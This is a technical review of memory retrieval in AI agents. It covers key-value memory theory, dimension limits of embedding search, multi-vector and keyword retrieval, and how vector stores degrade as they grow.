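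*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes a family of memories that compare the query with the keys and then apply a "separation operator" to push similar memories apart. With no separation, the weights are the raw similarities, which gives the memory Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. The classical Hopfield network is a memory of this kind in which the keys and values are the same. A polynomial operator gives dense associative memory, and softmax gives attention. A hard cut-off gives sparse distributed memory, which resembles threshold retrieval. Taking the maximum gives top-k retrieval with k = 1.

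Taking the maximum is ideal when there is no noise, but Gershman and colleagues warn that it can let small disturbances cause large errors. If a slight rewording of the query changed A's similarity to 0.78 and B's to 0.79, nearest-neighbour search would switch from A to B. At a sharpness of 8, A's weight would fall only from 53% to 48%. Top-k retrieval with k = 2 would return both records before and after the change, so it is less fragile than returning one.

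### What separate storage changes

Kohonen's memory multiplies each key by its value and adds the product to a single table of connection strengths. A vector store appends a new row instead, which leaves the existing keys and values, and their similarity to any query, unchanged. The store therefore has no crosstalk between stored contents and no equivalent of the abrupt failure at $0.138N$ patterns. A search also can't return a mixture of three records, since every result is a row the system wrote earlier.

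A new record can still change the ranking. If the store returns the two closest records, A and B, a new record with a similarity of 0.79 moves B to third place. B's text and score don't change, but the agent no longer sees B. A differently worded query may still retrieve B, which would be impossible if the new record had overwritten it.

Blending can also come back in the software around the store, for example in the embedding model. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained models that compute a text's embedding as the average of one vector per token (a word or part of a word). A record about two topics then gets a key between them. If the two topics had vectors of length 1 at right angles, the combined key would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. A query about one of the topics would match a record about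 that topic alone much better than it would match the combined record.

Merging and summarising records can also create something very like a spurious state. Suppose a traveller prefers aisle seats by day and window seats at night, and the system replaces the records of these two preferences with "The user has no fixed seat preference." Search will return the new record exactly as stored, but it matches nothing the traveller ever said.

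Blending can happen a third time when the language model reads several retrieved records at once, because attention averages over everything in the input. The model could attach one flight's departure time to another flight's destination, even though both records are correct. The similarity scores from the search don't predict this error, because the model computes its own queries and keys while reading.

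### Failure in retrieval

Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain also separates keys from values, with the keys in the hippocampus and the values in the neocortex. They argue that people forget mainly because they can't find a memory, and much less because it is gone. In a 1970 experiment, Richard Shiffrin showed people a series of word lists and asked them to recall the list before the latest one. Their performance depended on the length of the list they were recalling, but not on the length of the newer list. If new words had displaced old ones, a longer new list should have made recall worse. In another study, people learned to associate words with locations. As time passed, they recalled fewer of the locations, but they recalled the rest as precisely as before.

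In the paper's simulation, a small neural network learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and then trained only on distinguishing T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to about 9%. Each layer's final weights equal its starting weights plus one term for every training step, and each term pairs a key, the layer's input, with a value, the error signal. When the researchers multiplied the terms from the digit task by a large enough constant, the network could classify digits again without retraining.

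This rescue depended on knowing which terms came from the digit task, and the finished weights alone don't contain that information. Gershman and colleagues also call their links between the brain and key-value memory speculative. The claim is literally true of a vector store, though, because the old records remain as separate rows. A system that labels them by user or date can restrict a search to the relevant ones.

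The separation also lets designers optimise keys to be easy to tell apart and values to preserve the content. In a second simulation, training moved the keys of two classes of memories into opposite quadrants of a plane, while the values moved towards the features the network had to output. A Hopfield network can't do this because the same pattern serves as both key and value. Many vector stores don't do it either. The peanut allergy scored only 0.46 on the meal request because its key was the embedding of its own sentence. A key made from a description of when the fact matters, such as when ordering food, would probably have scored higher, and the value could have stayed the same.

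### How many combinations can a search return?

Even if a store has lost nothing, there may be sets of records that no query can retrieve together. For example, suppose four records lie at the north, east, south and west points of a circle, and the query is a direction. A query pointing north-east has north and east as its two nearest records. No query has north and south as its two nearest, because turning towards one means turning away from the other. Only four of the six pairs are possible. With 1,000 records on a circle, a query for two records can retrieve only neighbouring pairs, which are 1,000 of the 499,500 pairs.

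More dimensions make more combinations possible. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, a paper from Google DeepMind, calculated a minimum number of dimensions for retrieving every combination. Let the keys $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Suppose that for every set $S$ of $k$ records there is a query $u_S$, also of length 1, that gives each record in $S$ a score at least $2\gamma$ higher than any record outside it. The number $\gamma$ is the margin. Then

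$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d,$$

where the left-hand side is the number of different sets of $k$ records. The proof shows that the queries must be some distance apart and then counts how many can fit in the space.

1. Take two different sets, $S$ and $T$. Choose a record $i$ that is only in $S$ and a record $j$ that is only in $T$. By assumption, $u_S\cdot(a_i-a_j)\ge 2\gamma$ and $u_T\cdot(a_j-a_i)\ge 2\gamma$. Adding these gives $(u_S-u_T)\cdot(a_i-a_j)\ge 4\gamma$.
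2. The vector $a_i-a_j$ has a length of at most 2, because both keys have length 1. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so $u_S$ and $u_T$ are at least $2\gamma$ apart.
3. Draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around every query. The balls don't overlap, and they all lie inside one large ball of radius $1+\gamma$.
4. In $d$ dimensions, volume is proportional to the radius to the power $d$. The small balls' total volume can't exceed that of the large ball, so $\binom{n}{k}\gamma^d \le (1+\gamma)^d$. Dividing by $\gamma^d$ gives the bound.

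With 1,000 records, there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible sets of $k = 10$ records. For a margin of 0.1 (a score gap of 0.2), the right-hand side is $11^d$. Since $11^{22}$ is about $8\times10^{22}$ and $11^{23}$ is about $9\times10^{23}$, the store needs at least 23 dimensions. This minimum grows slowly with the number of records, rising to 52 dimensions for a million records and 90 for ten billion.

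Common embedding models produce between 768 and 4,096 numbers, so this leaves plenty of room. Weller and colleagues' figures for larger $k$ look more worrying. For a million records, they give minimums of 425 dimensions when $k = 100$ and 3,296 when $k = 1{,}000$. But a score gap of 0.2 is impossible in those cases however many dimensions there are. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, show that the largest possible gap is

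$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{k(n-1)(n-k)}},$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt{k}$ when $n$ is much larger than $k$. This is 0.32 for ten records and 0.1 for a hundred. A query of length 1 can't point strongly towards many different keys at once: if 100 keys are at right angles to each other, a query equally close to all of them has a similarity of only 0.1 to each. In a large store, no embedding can guarantee a gap of 0.2 for every set of more than 25 records.

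If any gap will do, however small, Wang and colleagues find that the necessary number of dimensions is proportional to $k$ and doesn't depend on the number of records. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026), Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues describe an older construction that needs $2k+1$ dimensions, or 21 for $k = 10$. But for 1,000 records, the gap they can guarantee is only about $10^{-66}$, which is much too small for the numerical precision of a real vector store. Okajima and Yoshida show more generally, in *What Limits Does Quantization Place on Dense Top-k Retrieval?* (2026), that with a fixed number of bits per coordinate, the dimension must grow at least in proportion to $k \ln n$ for $n$ records.

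For large margins, Bangachev and colleagues determined the number of dimensions needed, up to a constant factor. The best possible margin for retrieving every set of $k$ records is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, and a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is both necessary and sufficient for a margin of that order. Weller and colleagues' bound was slightly too low in this case. For fixed $k$, the required number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the number of records $n$, which helps explain how vectors with about a thousand numbers can serve collections of billions.

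These results all concern retrieving every possible combination of records. Finding one particular record is far easier. If the query equals the record's key, that record ranks first, even in two dimensions, as long as no other record has the same key. With a score gap of 0.2, the bound for retrieving any one of a million records is six dimensions, so an agent looking for the traveller's allergy is far from the limit. The bound matters more when one search must return several unrelated records. An agent that writes its own queries can often avoid this problem by searching for each record separately.

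### Training falls short of the geometry

Weller and colleagues also tested how close training comes to the bound. They had an optimiser adjust the vectors directly, without any text, using one vector for each record and one query for every pair of records. They added records until the optimiser could no longer find vectors that retrieved every pair. It first failed at 10 records with 4 dimensions, 36 with 10, 120 with 20 and 626 with 45. For 100 records, it needed 19 dimensions, although the bound was 4. A cubic curve fitted to these results predicts failure at about 4 million records with 1,024 dimensions and 250 million with 4,096.

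Those predictions depend on the training method. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, a loss function that is lower when a query's relevant records have a larger share of the softmax weight. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each combination of a query and a record as a separate yes-or-no question. With that loss, the vectors needed close to five dimensions, the theoretical minimum for pairs, almost regardless of the number of records. The cubic curve is therefore not a geometric limit on vectors. It may still matter in practice, because developers of text embedding models almost never use a sigmoid loss, which Weller and colleagues say has worked worse on text.

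To test real embedding models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a fictional person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Each question has two correct documents, which are always drawn from the same 46 and paired in nearly every possible way. A smaller version of the dataset contains only those 46 documents. The scores below are for models available in 2025 and show recall, the percentage of correct documents that appear in the top 2 or top 100 results.

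| Search method | 46 documents, top 2 | 50,000 documents, top 2 | 50,000 documents, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (one vector of 4,096 numbers) | 54.3% | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embedding (one vector of 3,072) | 33.7% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (one vector of 4,096) | 19.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 83.5% | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 97.8% | 85.7% | 93.6% |

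These failures are striking because the questions are simple. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that is now old, answered all 1,000 correctly when Weller and colleagues gave it the questions along with all 46 documents. A shortage of dimensions can't explain the embedding models' scores on this small version, because the models had thousands of dimensions, while the bound for 46 records is three and the directly optimised vectors needed 12. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests the models have other weaknesses.

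*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) kept the document vectors from two embedding models fixed and used an optimiser to search, for each question, for a query vector that ranked the correct documents above all the others. On LIMIT, the optimiser found one for every question, even with the document vectors from DistilBERT, a small and old model. The vectors of the 50,000 documents therefore allowed perfect retrieval. But the query vectors the models computed from the questions' text retrieved only 0.2% of the correct documents with DistilBERT and 1.5% with Qwen3.

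Training on similar questions barely helped. After fine-tuning on 700 of the questions, Qwen3 answered all 700 perfectly, but its recall on the other 300 was 6.8%, even though all 46 people had appeared as correct answers during training. The model had apparently memorised which people went with each question without learning to match an item in a question to the same item in a document. Weller and colleagues had seen the same pattern with another model. Training it on questions about other items raised top-10 recall to at most 2.8%, while training it on the test questions themselves gave a top-2 recall of 96.5%.

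Wikum and colleagues found similar gaps on most of the 20 datasets they tested. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions in 12 categories, fine-tuned Qwen3 averaged 98% recall on the training questions and 25% on new ones, although the document vectors would have allowed at least 90% in every category. The clearest exception was a collection about Covid-19, where a typical question has more than 500 relevant documents. Even the best query vectors the optimiser found there reached only 49% with DistilBERT and 74% with Qwen3. The theory also predicts trouble when each query has many relevant records.

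This test is easier than real retrieval. The optimiser is given the correct answer when it sets the query vector, and with 768 or 2,560 numbers to adjust, it can single out a few documents in many ways. The test therefore proves that a suitable vector exists, but not that a model could compute it from the question. Wikum and colleagues also prove that learning can be the obstacle. They construct a task in which the correct documents depend on whether a query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so changing one word can change the whole answer. A small neural network can represent the solution perfectly, but a learner given only averages over the training data would need exponentially many such averages to do better than chance. The task is contrived, and an algorithm that examines individual examples can solve it quickly, so the proof is not evidence that ordinary retrieval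 is hard for this reason.

Research on product search gives more weight to dimension. In a manual analysis of 500 failed searches, *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 40.2% of them to vectors too short for the task. When the researchers cut embeddings to lengths between 8 and 384 numbers, easy queries reached their best results at 32, while hard ones needed 256. Recall levelled off above a certain length. Embeddings of 384 numbers are half as long as DistilBERT's, so some of these failures may be due to dimension. But a person reading failed results can't easily tell whether a better query vector existed, which the optimiser of Wikum and colleagues does check.

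### More vectors, or plain words

GTE-ModernColBERT, the best of the neural search models on LIMIT, keeps one vector for each token instead of averaging them. To score a record, it takes each token of the query, finds the most similar token in the record, and adds up these best similarities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \max_j\; q_i\cdot r_j,$$

where $q_i$ and $r_j$ are the vectors of the query's and the record's tokens. The word "peanuts" in a query can then match "peanuts" in a record directly, whatever else the record mentions. In Wikum and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning raised this model's recall on new LIMIT questions to 99.8%, compared with 6.8% for Qwen3. Its score before fine-tuning was 53%, against 23% in Weller and colleagues' tests, so small differences between the two papers' results mean little. The gap between 99.8% and 6.8% is too large for that to matter.

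Theory also supports using several vectors. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons had not ruled out that a single vector with as many numbers as all the token vectors combined could do just as well. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed tasks in which a single vector must be exponentially long to rank all relevant documents above irrelevant ones, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate total size are enough. On their benchmark, ANDOR, single-vector models did poorly and improved only marginally with fine-tuning, whereas multi-vector models improved substantially.

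The extra vectors take up storage, about 100 vectors per record for documents as long as those in LIMIT, and they don't always improve retrieval. On BRIGHT, where relevant documents often share few words with the question, fine-tuned GTE-ModernColBERT averaged 18% recall on new questions, compared with 25% for Qwen3, and had lower recall in nine of the 12 categories. Qwen3 is a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several vectors, but it does show that token matching can't replace a model's understanding of the question.

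BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight. This is equivalent to using a vector with one dimension for each word in the vocabulary and a value of zero in nearly all of them. LIMIT suits BM25 because its questions and correct documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents of LIMIT's small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector models. An agent that needs to find names, dates or error codes has good reason to include keyword search, though it will do little to help connect a meal order with an allergy.

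### What additional dimensions buy

If embedding models use so little of the available geometry, longer vectors should help only up to a point. Killingback and colleagues measured this by training 13 models, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with embeddings of between 32 and 28,672 numbers. They measured how well each model distinguished a relevant passage from 256 random ones, using a loss for which lower values are better. For a given model, the loss followed a power law in the dimension $D$:

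$$L(D) = \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}} + \delta.$$

The constant $\delta$ is the loss that remains no matter how long the vectors are. For a model with 41 million parameters, tested on 150 web-search queries, the fitted values were $A = 158.77$, $\alpha = 1.48$ and $\delta = 0.341$. With these values, the formula gives a loss of 1.28 with 32 dimensions, 0.38 with 256 and 0.35 with 1,024. Going from 32 to 256 dimensions removes most of the avoidable loss, and going from 256 to 1,024 removes little more.

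A second law adds a term for the number of parameters, $N$:

$$L(D,N) = \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{N^{\beta}} + \delta,$$

where $\beta$ is now a fitted exponent. Since each term has its own floor, longer vectors can't make up for a model that is too small. On the same queries, a model with 29 million parameters and about 8,000 dimensions did worse than the 41-million-parameter model with 256. A developer with limited storage will often do better with a larger embedding model and shorter vectors.

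However, random passages are easy to reject. Two records about different flights to Oslo are much harder to tell apart than a flight and a recipe, but the test seldom includes passages that similar. LIMIT includes many, and on it longer vectors kept improving recall up to greater lengths. Gemini Embedding's top-100 recall rose from 1.2% with 256 numbers per vector to 8.1% with 1,024 and 10.0% with 3,072.

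The laws were also less reliable on unfamiliar material. Killingback and colleagues trained their models on web-search data, then tested them on legal questions and on finding scientific papers from descriptions. Longer vectors still generally helped, but the results were erratic, and several models got worse at finding papers as their vectors grew. The researchers suspect that these models, which had learned partly by imitating another model's scores, used the extra dimensions to imitate those scores more closely and so generalised less well. An agent's notes about its past tasks are unlike web-search data too, so a developer can't assume that the same law will predict how many dimensions the notes need.

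## Do stored memories crowd each other out as the store grows?

New records in a vector store can push older ones out of the search results. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), Barman, Starenky and colleagues argue that this happens so regularly that a vector store's forgetting follows the same curve as a person's. Their follow-up, *The Price of Meaning* (2026), offers a proof that a broad class of memory systems organised by meaning can't avoid it. Other groups have found that irrelevant records usually make retrieval worse. The loss ranges from almost nothing to more than 80%, depending mainly on how similar the records are and how the software searches them.

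### The forgetting experiment

Human forgetting roughly follows a power law: the share of memories that people can still recall at age $t$ is proportional to $t^{-b}$, with $b$ around 0.5. To look for the same curve in a vector store, Barman and colleagues stored 1,000 facts with dates spread over 30 simulated days and queried them on day 30. Each record's score was its cosine similarity to the query, reduced according to its age in days:

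$$\text{score} = \cos(q,k)\,(1+\beta t)^{-1/2}.$$

A query succeeded if the right record ranked first. With no competing records, the fitted power-law exponent $b$ was about 0.009, which means that recall falls by 3% between day 1 and day 30. With 10,000 other sentences in the store, $b$ averaged 0.460 over five runs (range 0.342 to 0.823). At that average, recall falls by 79% over the same period.

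The forgetting curve requires both competition and an age penalty, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the two, as Barman and colleagues do when they conclude that competition produces forgetting and time does not. In a ranking, a lower score does no harm unless another record can overtake it, so an age penalty without competitors was bound to have little effect. But competitors without an age penalty would have hurt old and new records equally, and the exponent would have been close to zero because it measures only the difference between old and new.

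The age penalty can also be severe. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.20, which reduces a 30-day-old record's score to 38% of its similarity. A record stored today with a similarity of only 0.4 then outranks a perfect match from a month ago. In their embedding model, BGE-large, even unrelated single words have a similarity of about 0.7. They chose this $\beta$ because it reproduced the earlier exponent, so the agreement between the two papers' exponents, 0.460 and 0.440, is not independent confirmation.

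### Similar competitors, noise and dimension

In a second experiment, Barman and colleagues took one target sentence from each of 200 Wikipedia articles and added competing sentences from either the same articles or different ones. They also compressed BGE-large's vectors from 1,024 numbers to shorter lengths.

| Dimensions | Competing sentences | Exponent | Correct record ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
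| 64 | None | 0.009 | 99.0% |
| 64 | 10,000 from other articles | 0.078 | 91.7% |
| 64 | 10,000 from the same articles | 0.105 | 87.8% |
| 64 | 40,000 from the same articles | 0.161 | 81.4% |
| 128 | 40,000 from the same articles | 0.020 | 97.8% |
| 256 | 40,000 from the same articles | 0.003 | 99.5% |
| 1,024 | 40,000 from the same articles | 0.002 | 99.8% |

Sentences on the same subject do more damage, as interference theory predicts. But 10,000 competitors raised the exponent only to about 0.1 here, so the close match with human forgetting depends on the settings of the first experiment. At the model's full length, 40,000 similar sentences did almost no harm.

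Much of the protection from extra dimensions probably comes from the way the experiment simulated imperfect queries. Each query was the target's own vector plus random noise that grew with the target's age. If a competitor has similarity $c$ to the target, the noise makes it overtake the target with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{s}\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (This leaves out the age penalty.) The total length of the noise was the same in every version, about 0.82 for a 30-day-old record, so more dimensions meant less noise in each. For a competitor with a similarity of 0.9, the formula gives a 1.5% chance of overtaking the target in 64 dimensions, 0.1% in 128 and practically zero in 1,024.

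The 99.8% at full length may be too optimistic for an agent's memory. Random noise mostly points in directions that don't affect the ranking, but a real query differs from the record it needs in meaning, which is also how the other records in the store differ from each other. For example, "Order me a meal" needs the record "The user is allergic to peanuts", although the two sentences mean different things.

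*The Price of Meaning* contains an unintended check of this explanation. Barman and colleagues lengthened BGE-large's vectors to 4,096 numbers by adding zeros, which can't change the similarity between any two records. They write that the exponent stays at about 0.31, but in their results it is 0.831 for the original vectors and 0.308 for the lengthened ones. Noise spread over four times as many coordinates would explain the drop. Compressing the vectors to 64 numbers also lowered the exponent, to 0.370, which contradicts the earlier paper's finding that fewer dimensions meant more forgetting.

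### How many dimensions do embeddings use?

Barman and colleagues believe that real systems are more vulnerable than their nominal dimensions imply, because embeddings vary mostly in a few directions. The number of directions in which they actually vary is their effective dimension. One way to estimate it is the participation ratio,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

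where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one direction has a variance of 10 and ten others have a variance of 1, it is only 3.6, although the embeddings vary in eleven directions.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* reports that three models with 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers per vector all have effective dimensions of about 16, and uses this to explain why the smallest, MiniLM, failed. MiniLM ranked the right sentence first for only 26.8% of queries when there were no competitors from the same articles, and for none when there were 20 per target. But BGE-large has nearly the same effective dimension (16.3 against MiniLM's 15.7) and got 99.8% right with ten times as many competitors, so something else must have caused MiniLM's failure. A low fitted exponent doesn't guarantee a good memory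 either, since the exponent was zero when MiniLM failed on every query, regardless of the memory's age.

The figure of 16 has not held up either. For BGE-large, *The Price of Meaning* reports a participation ratio of 158, and an estimate of 10.6 from the Levina–Bickel estimator, which measures how many directions are available within a small neighbourhood. It attributes the earlier figure to a calculation on embeddings already projected onto their main directions. The earlier paper found that 19 directions held 99% of the variance for all three models, while the later one needed 642 for BGE-large. If the projection kept only about 20 directions, it would have limited any model's effective dimension to about 20.

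Barman and colleagues argue that the local estimate of dimension is the one that matters, because records compete with their near neighbours. That is reasonable, and the choice of estimate strongly affects the theory's predictions. In their theory, the share of all records within a small distance of a given record is proportional to that distance raised to the power of the local dimension. Halving the distance divides the share by about 1,550 if the dimension is 10.6, but by about $10^{47}$ if it is 158.

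### The retention formula

Call this share the mass $m$ of a record's neighbourhood. If new records arrive independently, each has a probability $m$ of landing in the neighbourhood. The chance that none of $n$ arrivals does so is $(1-m)^n$, which for small $m$ is close to

$$R = e^{-mn}.$$

Under the retention formula in *The Price of Meaning*, retention approaches zero as the store keeps growing, however small the share of new records that land in a memory's neighbourhood. If a neighbourhood receives one in every 10,000 new records, retention is 37% after 10,000 arrivals and 0.7% after 50,000.

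The formula counts a memory as lost as soon as one new record lands in its neighbourhood, even if that record never outranks it. This is much stricter than an agent needs, because under top-k retrieval with k = 10, a record disappears from the results only when at least ten others rank above it. The table compares three definitions of success for the same neighbourhood. The middle column assumes that all records in the neighbourhood are equally likely to rank first, and the last assumes, pessimistically, that every new record outranks the old one.

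| New records in the store | No newcomer in the neighbourhood | Old record ranks first | Old record in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 20% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 10% | 46% |
| 200,000 | Practically 0% | 5% | 0.5% |

Retention falls towards zero in every column, so the theorem's qualitative conclusion still holds. But a store can grow far larger before a typical search fails, and retrieving more results delays failure further. In one simulation in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, the correct record ranked between second and twentieth for 3.66% of queries. Barman and colleagues compare these cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but an agent that retrieves 20 records would have found the correct one every time.

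The human forgetting curve is a power law rather than an exponential, so the theory needs another step to reproduce it. Barman and colleagues assume that similar records arrive at a rate proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, which makes the retention of each record $e^{-ct^{1-\alpha}}$. The constant $c$ is larger for records in crowded neighbourhoods, so they are lost sooner than isolated ones. Averaged over all records, retention can follow a power law with exponent $\beta'(1-\alpha)$, where $\beta'$ describes how common isolated records are. They measured $\alpha$ as 0.459 on Wikipedia but assumed a range for $\beta'$ that they consider reasonable, so the theory is compatible with the human exponent but doesn't predict it.

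### Words that were not on the list

In a classic psychology experiment, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "awake" and "tired". About 55% of the time, they later claim to remember "sleep", which was not on the list. Barman and colleagues repeated the test with embeddings of 24 published lists, each with 15 studied words and one unstudied lure like "sleep". At a similarity threshold of 0.82, no unrelated word passed, but 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%) did.

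The rate's closeness to 55% means little, because the rate depends on the threshold. On the four lists with detailed results, studied words scored 1.000 because each matched its own stored vector exactly. The lures scored between 0.82 and 0.84, and unrelated words scored about 0.7. A threshold of 0.9 would have accepted every studied word on those lists and rejected all four lures.

*The Price of Meaning* nevertheless proves that in some situations no threshold works. Suppose that a query $w$ gives each studied item $x_i$ a score of at least $\tau$, and that the lure is a weighted average of the studied items, $c = \sum_i a_i x_i$, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Then

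$$w\cdot c = \sum_i a_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i a_i\,\tau = \tau.$$

Any threshold low enough to accept all the studied items therefore accepts the lure too. For example, with the query (1, 0), the items (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.6 and 0.8. The lure halfway between them, (0.7, 0.7), scores 0.7, so a threshold that excludes it also excludes the first item. The same holds for cosine similarity when the lure's score is positive, because stretching the lure to length 1 can only raise that score.

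A lure can be retrieved even if it is only close to the average of the studied items. If it lies a distance $\delta$ from that average, the query has length 1, and every studied item scores at least $m$ above the threshold $\tau$, then the lure scores at least $\tau + m - \delta$. It is therefore retrieved whenever $\delta$ is smaller than $m$. Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures met this condition.

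The theorem applies when one query has to accept several items at once. It doesn't apply to checking whether a particular word is in the store, because the software can compare the word with every stored vector and take the highest similarity. That is why a threshold of 0.9 could work on the word lists. The theorem does apply when an agent must use a single search to return the traveller's May and July flights to Oslo but leave out a June flight whose embedding lies between them. The agent can select the right flights by filtering on dates, but not by similarity.

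### Five kinds of memory

To find out whether these problems extend beyond vector search, Barman and colleagues ran related tests on five kinds of memory.

| Memory | Effect of similar facts | Lures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Vector store with BGE-large | Exponent of 0.440 with 10,000 competitors | 58% |
| Graph that links similar MiniLM embeddings | Exponent of 0.478 with 10,000 competitors | 21% |
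| Facts listed in a language model's input | Collapse near 120 competitors | 0% |
| Facts the language model learned in training | Accuracy falls from 100% to 11% as similar facts become more common | 0% |
| Keyword search, with a language model rating the results | Exponent of 0 | 0% |

The language model rejected every lure because it could read the list and check it. Its accuracy collapsed near 120 competitors, though less suddenly than the paper's description of a cliff suggests. The fitted curve gives an accuracy of 89% with 50 competitors, 65% with 100 and 8% with 200. This limit is specific to one set-up and one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tested newer methods for finding documents inside a model's own input, using the LIMIT questions about who likes what. Two of the methods collapsed by 2,500 documents, but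 a third kept working up to 10,000.

Keyword search showed no interference, but its results agreed with those of semantic search on only 15.5% of queries. Barman and colleagues argue that keyword search avoids confusion because it doesn't match by meaning. The low agreement doesn't prove that keyword search was less useful, because semantic search may have been wrong in some of the cases where the two disagreed. Larger tests also show that keyword search is not immune to interference on ordinary questions.

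### Growing document collections

Both papers disclose their authors' financial interest in Dynamis Labs, whose public repository hosts the code. Tests by other groups avoid this conflict of interest and use real questions instead of noisy copies of the stored vectors.

In *As We May Search*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) tested MiniLM on 200 web-search questions. This model had failed completely in Barman and colleagues' simulation. They scored the results with nDCG@10, which is 1 when the relevant passages come first and falls as they move down the top ten. MiniLM's score fell from 0.990 with 1,000 passages to 0.910 with 100,000, 0.789 with 500,000 and 0.736 with a million. Keyword search fell from 0.835 to 0.409 over the same range.

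These results fit the idea that some records are far more exposed than others, because the decline should slow once the most exposed records have dropped out. If all records had neighbourhoods of the same mass, the loss up to 100,000 passages would imply a score of about 0.42 at a million, well below the actual 0.736. This comparison is rough because nDCG gives partial credit for lower ranks.

Similar records make the decline much steeper. *FormBench* (2026) tests searches for fine details in patents on chemical formulations, where many passages closely resemble the correct one. As the number of distracting passages grew from about 23,000 to 749,000, all ten models got worse. The score of OpenAI's large embedding model fell from 0.497 to 0.235, and Voyage-3.5's fell from 0.341 to 0.063, a loss of 82%. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained on similar material lost only 31%. *RARE*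 (2026) compared retrieval from legal, financial and patent collections and found that failures were more closely related to how similar the passages were than to how redundant they were. In a much smaller test with 20 questions about company finances, *Aethel* (2026) reports that the score for vector search fell from 0.840 to 0.450 as the collection grew from 100 to 4,123 passages, while the score for keyword search fell from 0.800 to 0.700.

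Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, isolated the effect of collection size. They kept the same 32 questions and the same 16 documents containing the answers, and added randomly chosen documents from the Wyoming Department of Transportation. Each search returned ten passages.

| Documents in the store | Share of results from the right documents | Share of the right documents found |
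|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83% | 100% |
| 54 | 76% | 98% |
| 200 | 56% | 93% |
| 700 | 36% | 84% |
| 1,128 | 28% | 75% |

As the store grows, searches return many irrelevant passages long before they stop finding the right documents. At 200 documents, nearly half of the results are irrelevant, but the search still finds 93% of the right documents.

In the department's collection, 22 traffic documents supply 35% of all passages, while design manuals supply 1.6%. For questions about design manuals, 53% of the results came from other categories. Across seven state transportation departments, Subedi and colleagues found that questions about smaller categories generally returned more material from other categories. An agent with hundreds of notes about flights and one about an allergy may have the same problem.

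Restricting each search to the right category raised the share of results from that category from 77% to about 85%, but didn't significantly improve the answers. On a different collection, sending every question to a single category cut correct answers from 78% to 56%, because the software often chose the wrong category. Combining results from likely categories with a search of the whole store raised correct answers to 83%.

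### Agents with longer histories

LongMemEval is a set of 500 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. It has two versions, with histories that average 48 sessions in one and 475 in the other. In *Back to Basics*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the relevant material several methods retrieved in each version.

| Method | Top 3, 48 sessions | Top 3, 475 sessions | Top 10, 48 sessions | Top 10, 475 sessions |
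|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 67% | 38% | 86% | 62% |
| Contriever | 71% | 45% | 90% | 67% |
| MemGAS | 79% | 51% | 93% | 77% |
| Nano-Memory | 77% | 53% | 94% | 76% |

Top-three retrieval scores fell by 24 to 29 percentage points for all four methods when the history grew tenfold. Two of the methods, MPNet and Contriever, are plain embedding models. MemGAS groups memories at several levels of detail, and Wu and colleagues' Nano-Memory scores each session by its single best-matching exchange. Retrieving ten sessions instead of three made up for most of the loss.

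Retrieving more segments can also make answers worse. In Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues' *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), answers improved as the number of retrieved segments rose from 5 to 15, then got slightly worse at 20.

A final answer can hold up better or worse than retrieval. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, kept the evidence for each LongMemEval question fixed and added up to 400 irrelevant sessions, which took the average history from 4,200 tokens to about a million. They counted an answer as a success only if it was correct and the agent had searched its memory at most twice. These are the results for the largest agent they tested, Qwen3-235B:

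| Memory system | Evidence only | With 400 irrelevant sessions |
|---|---|---|
| LiCoMemory | 81% | 80% |
| OpenClaw | 74% | 70% |
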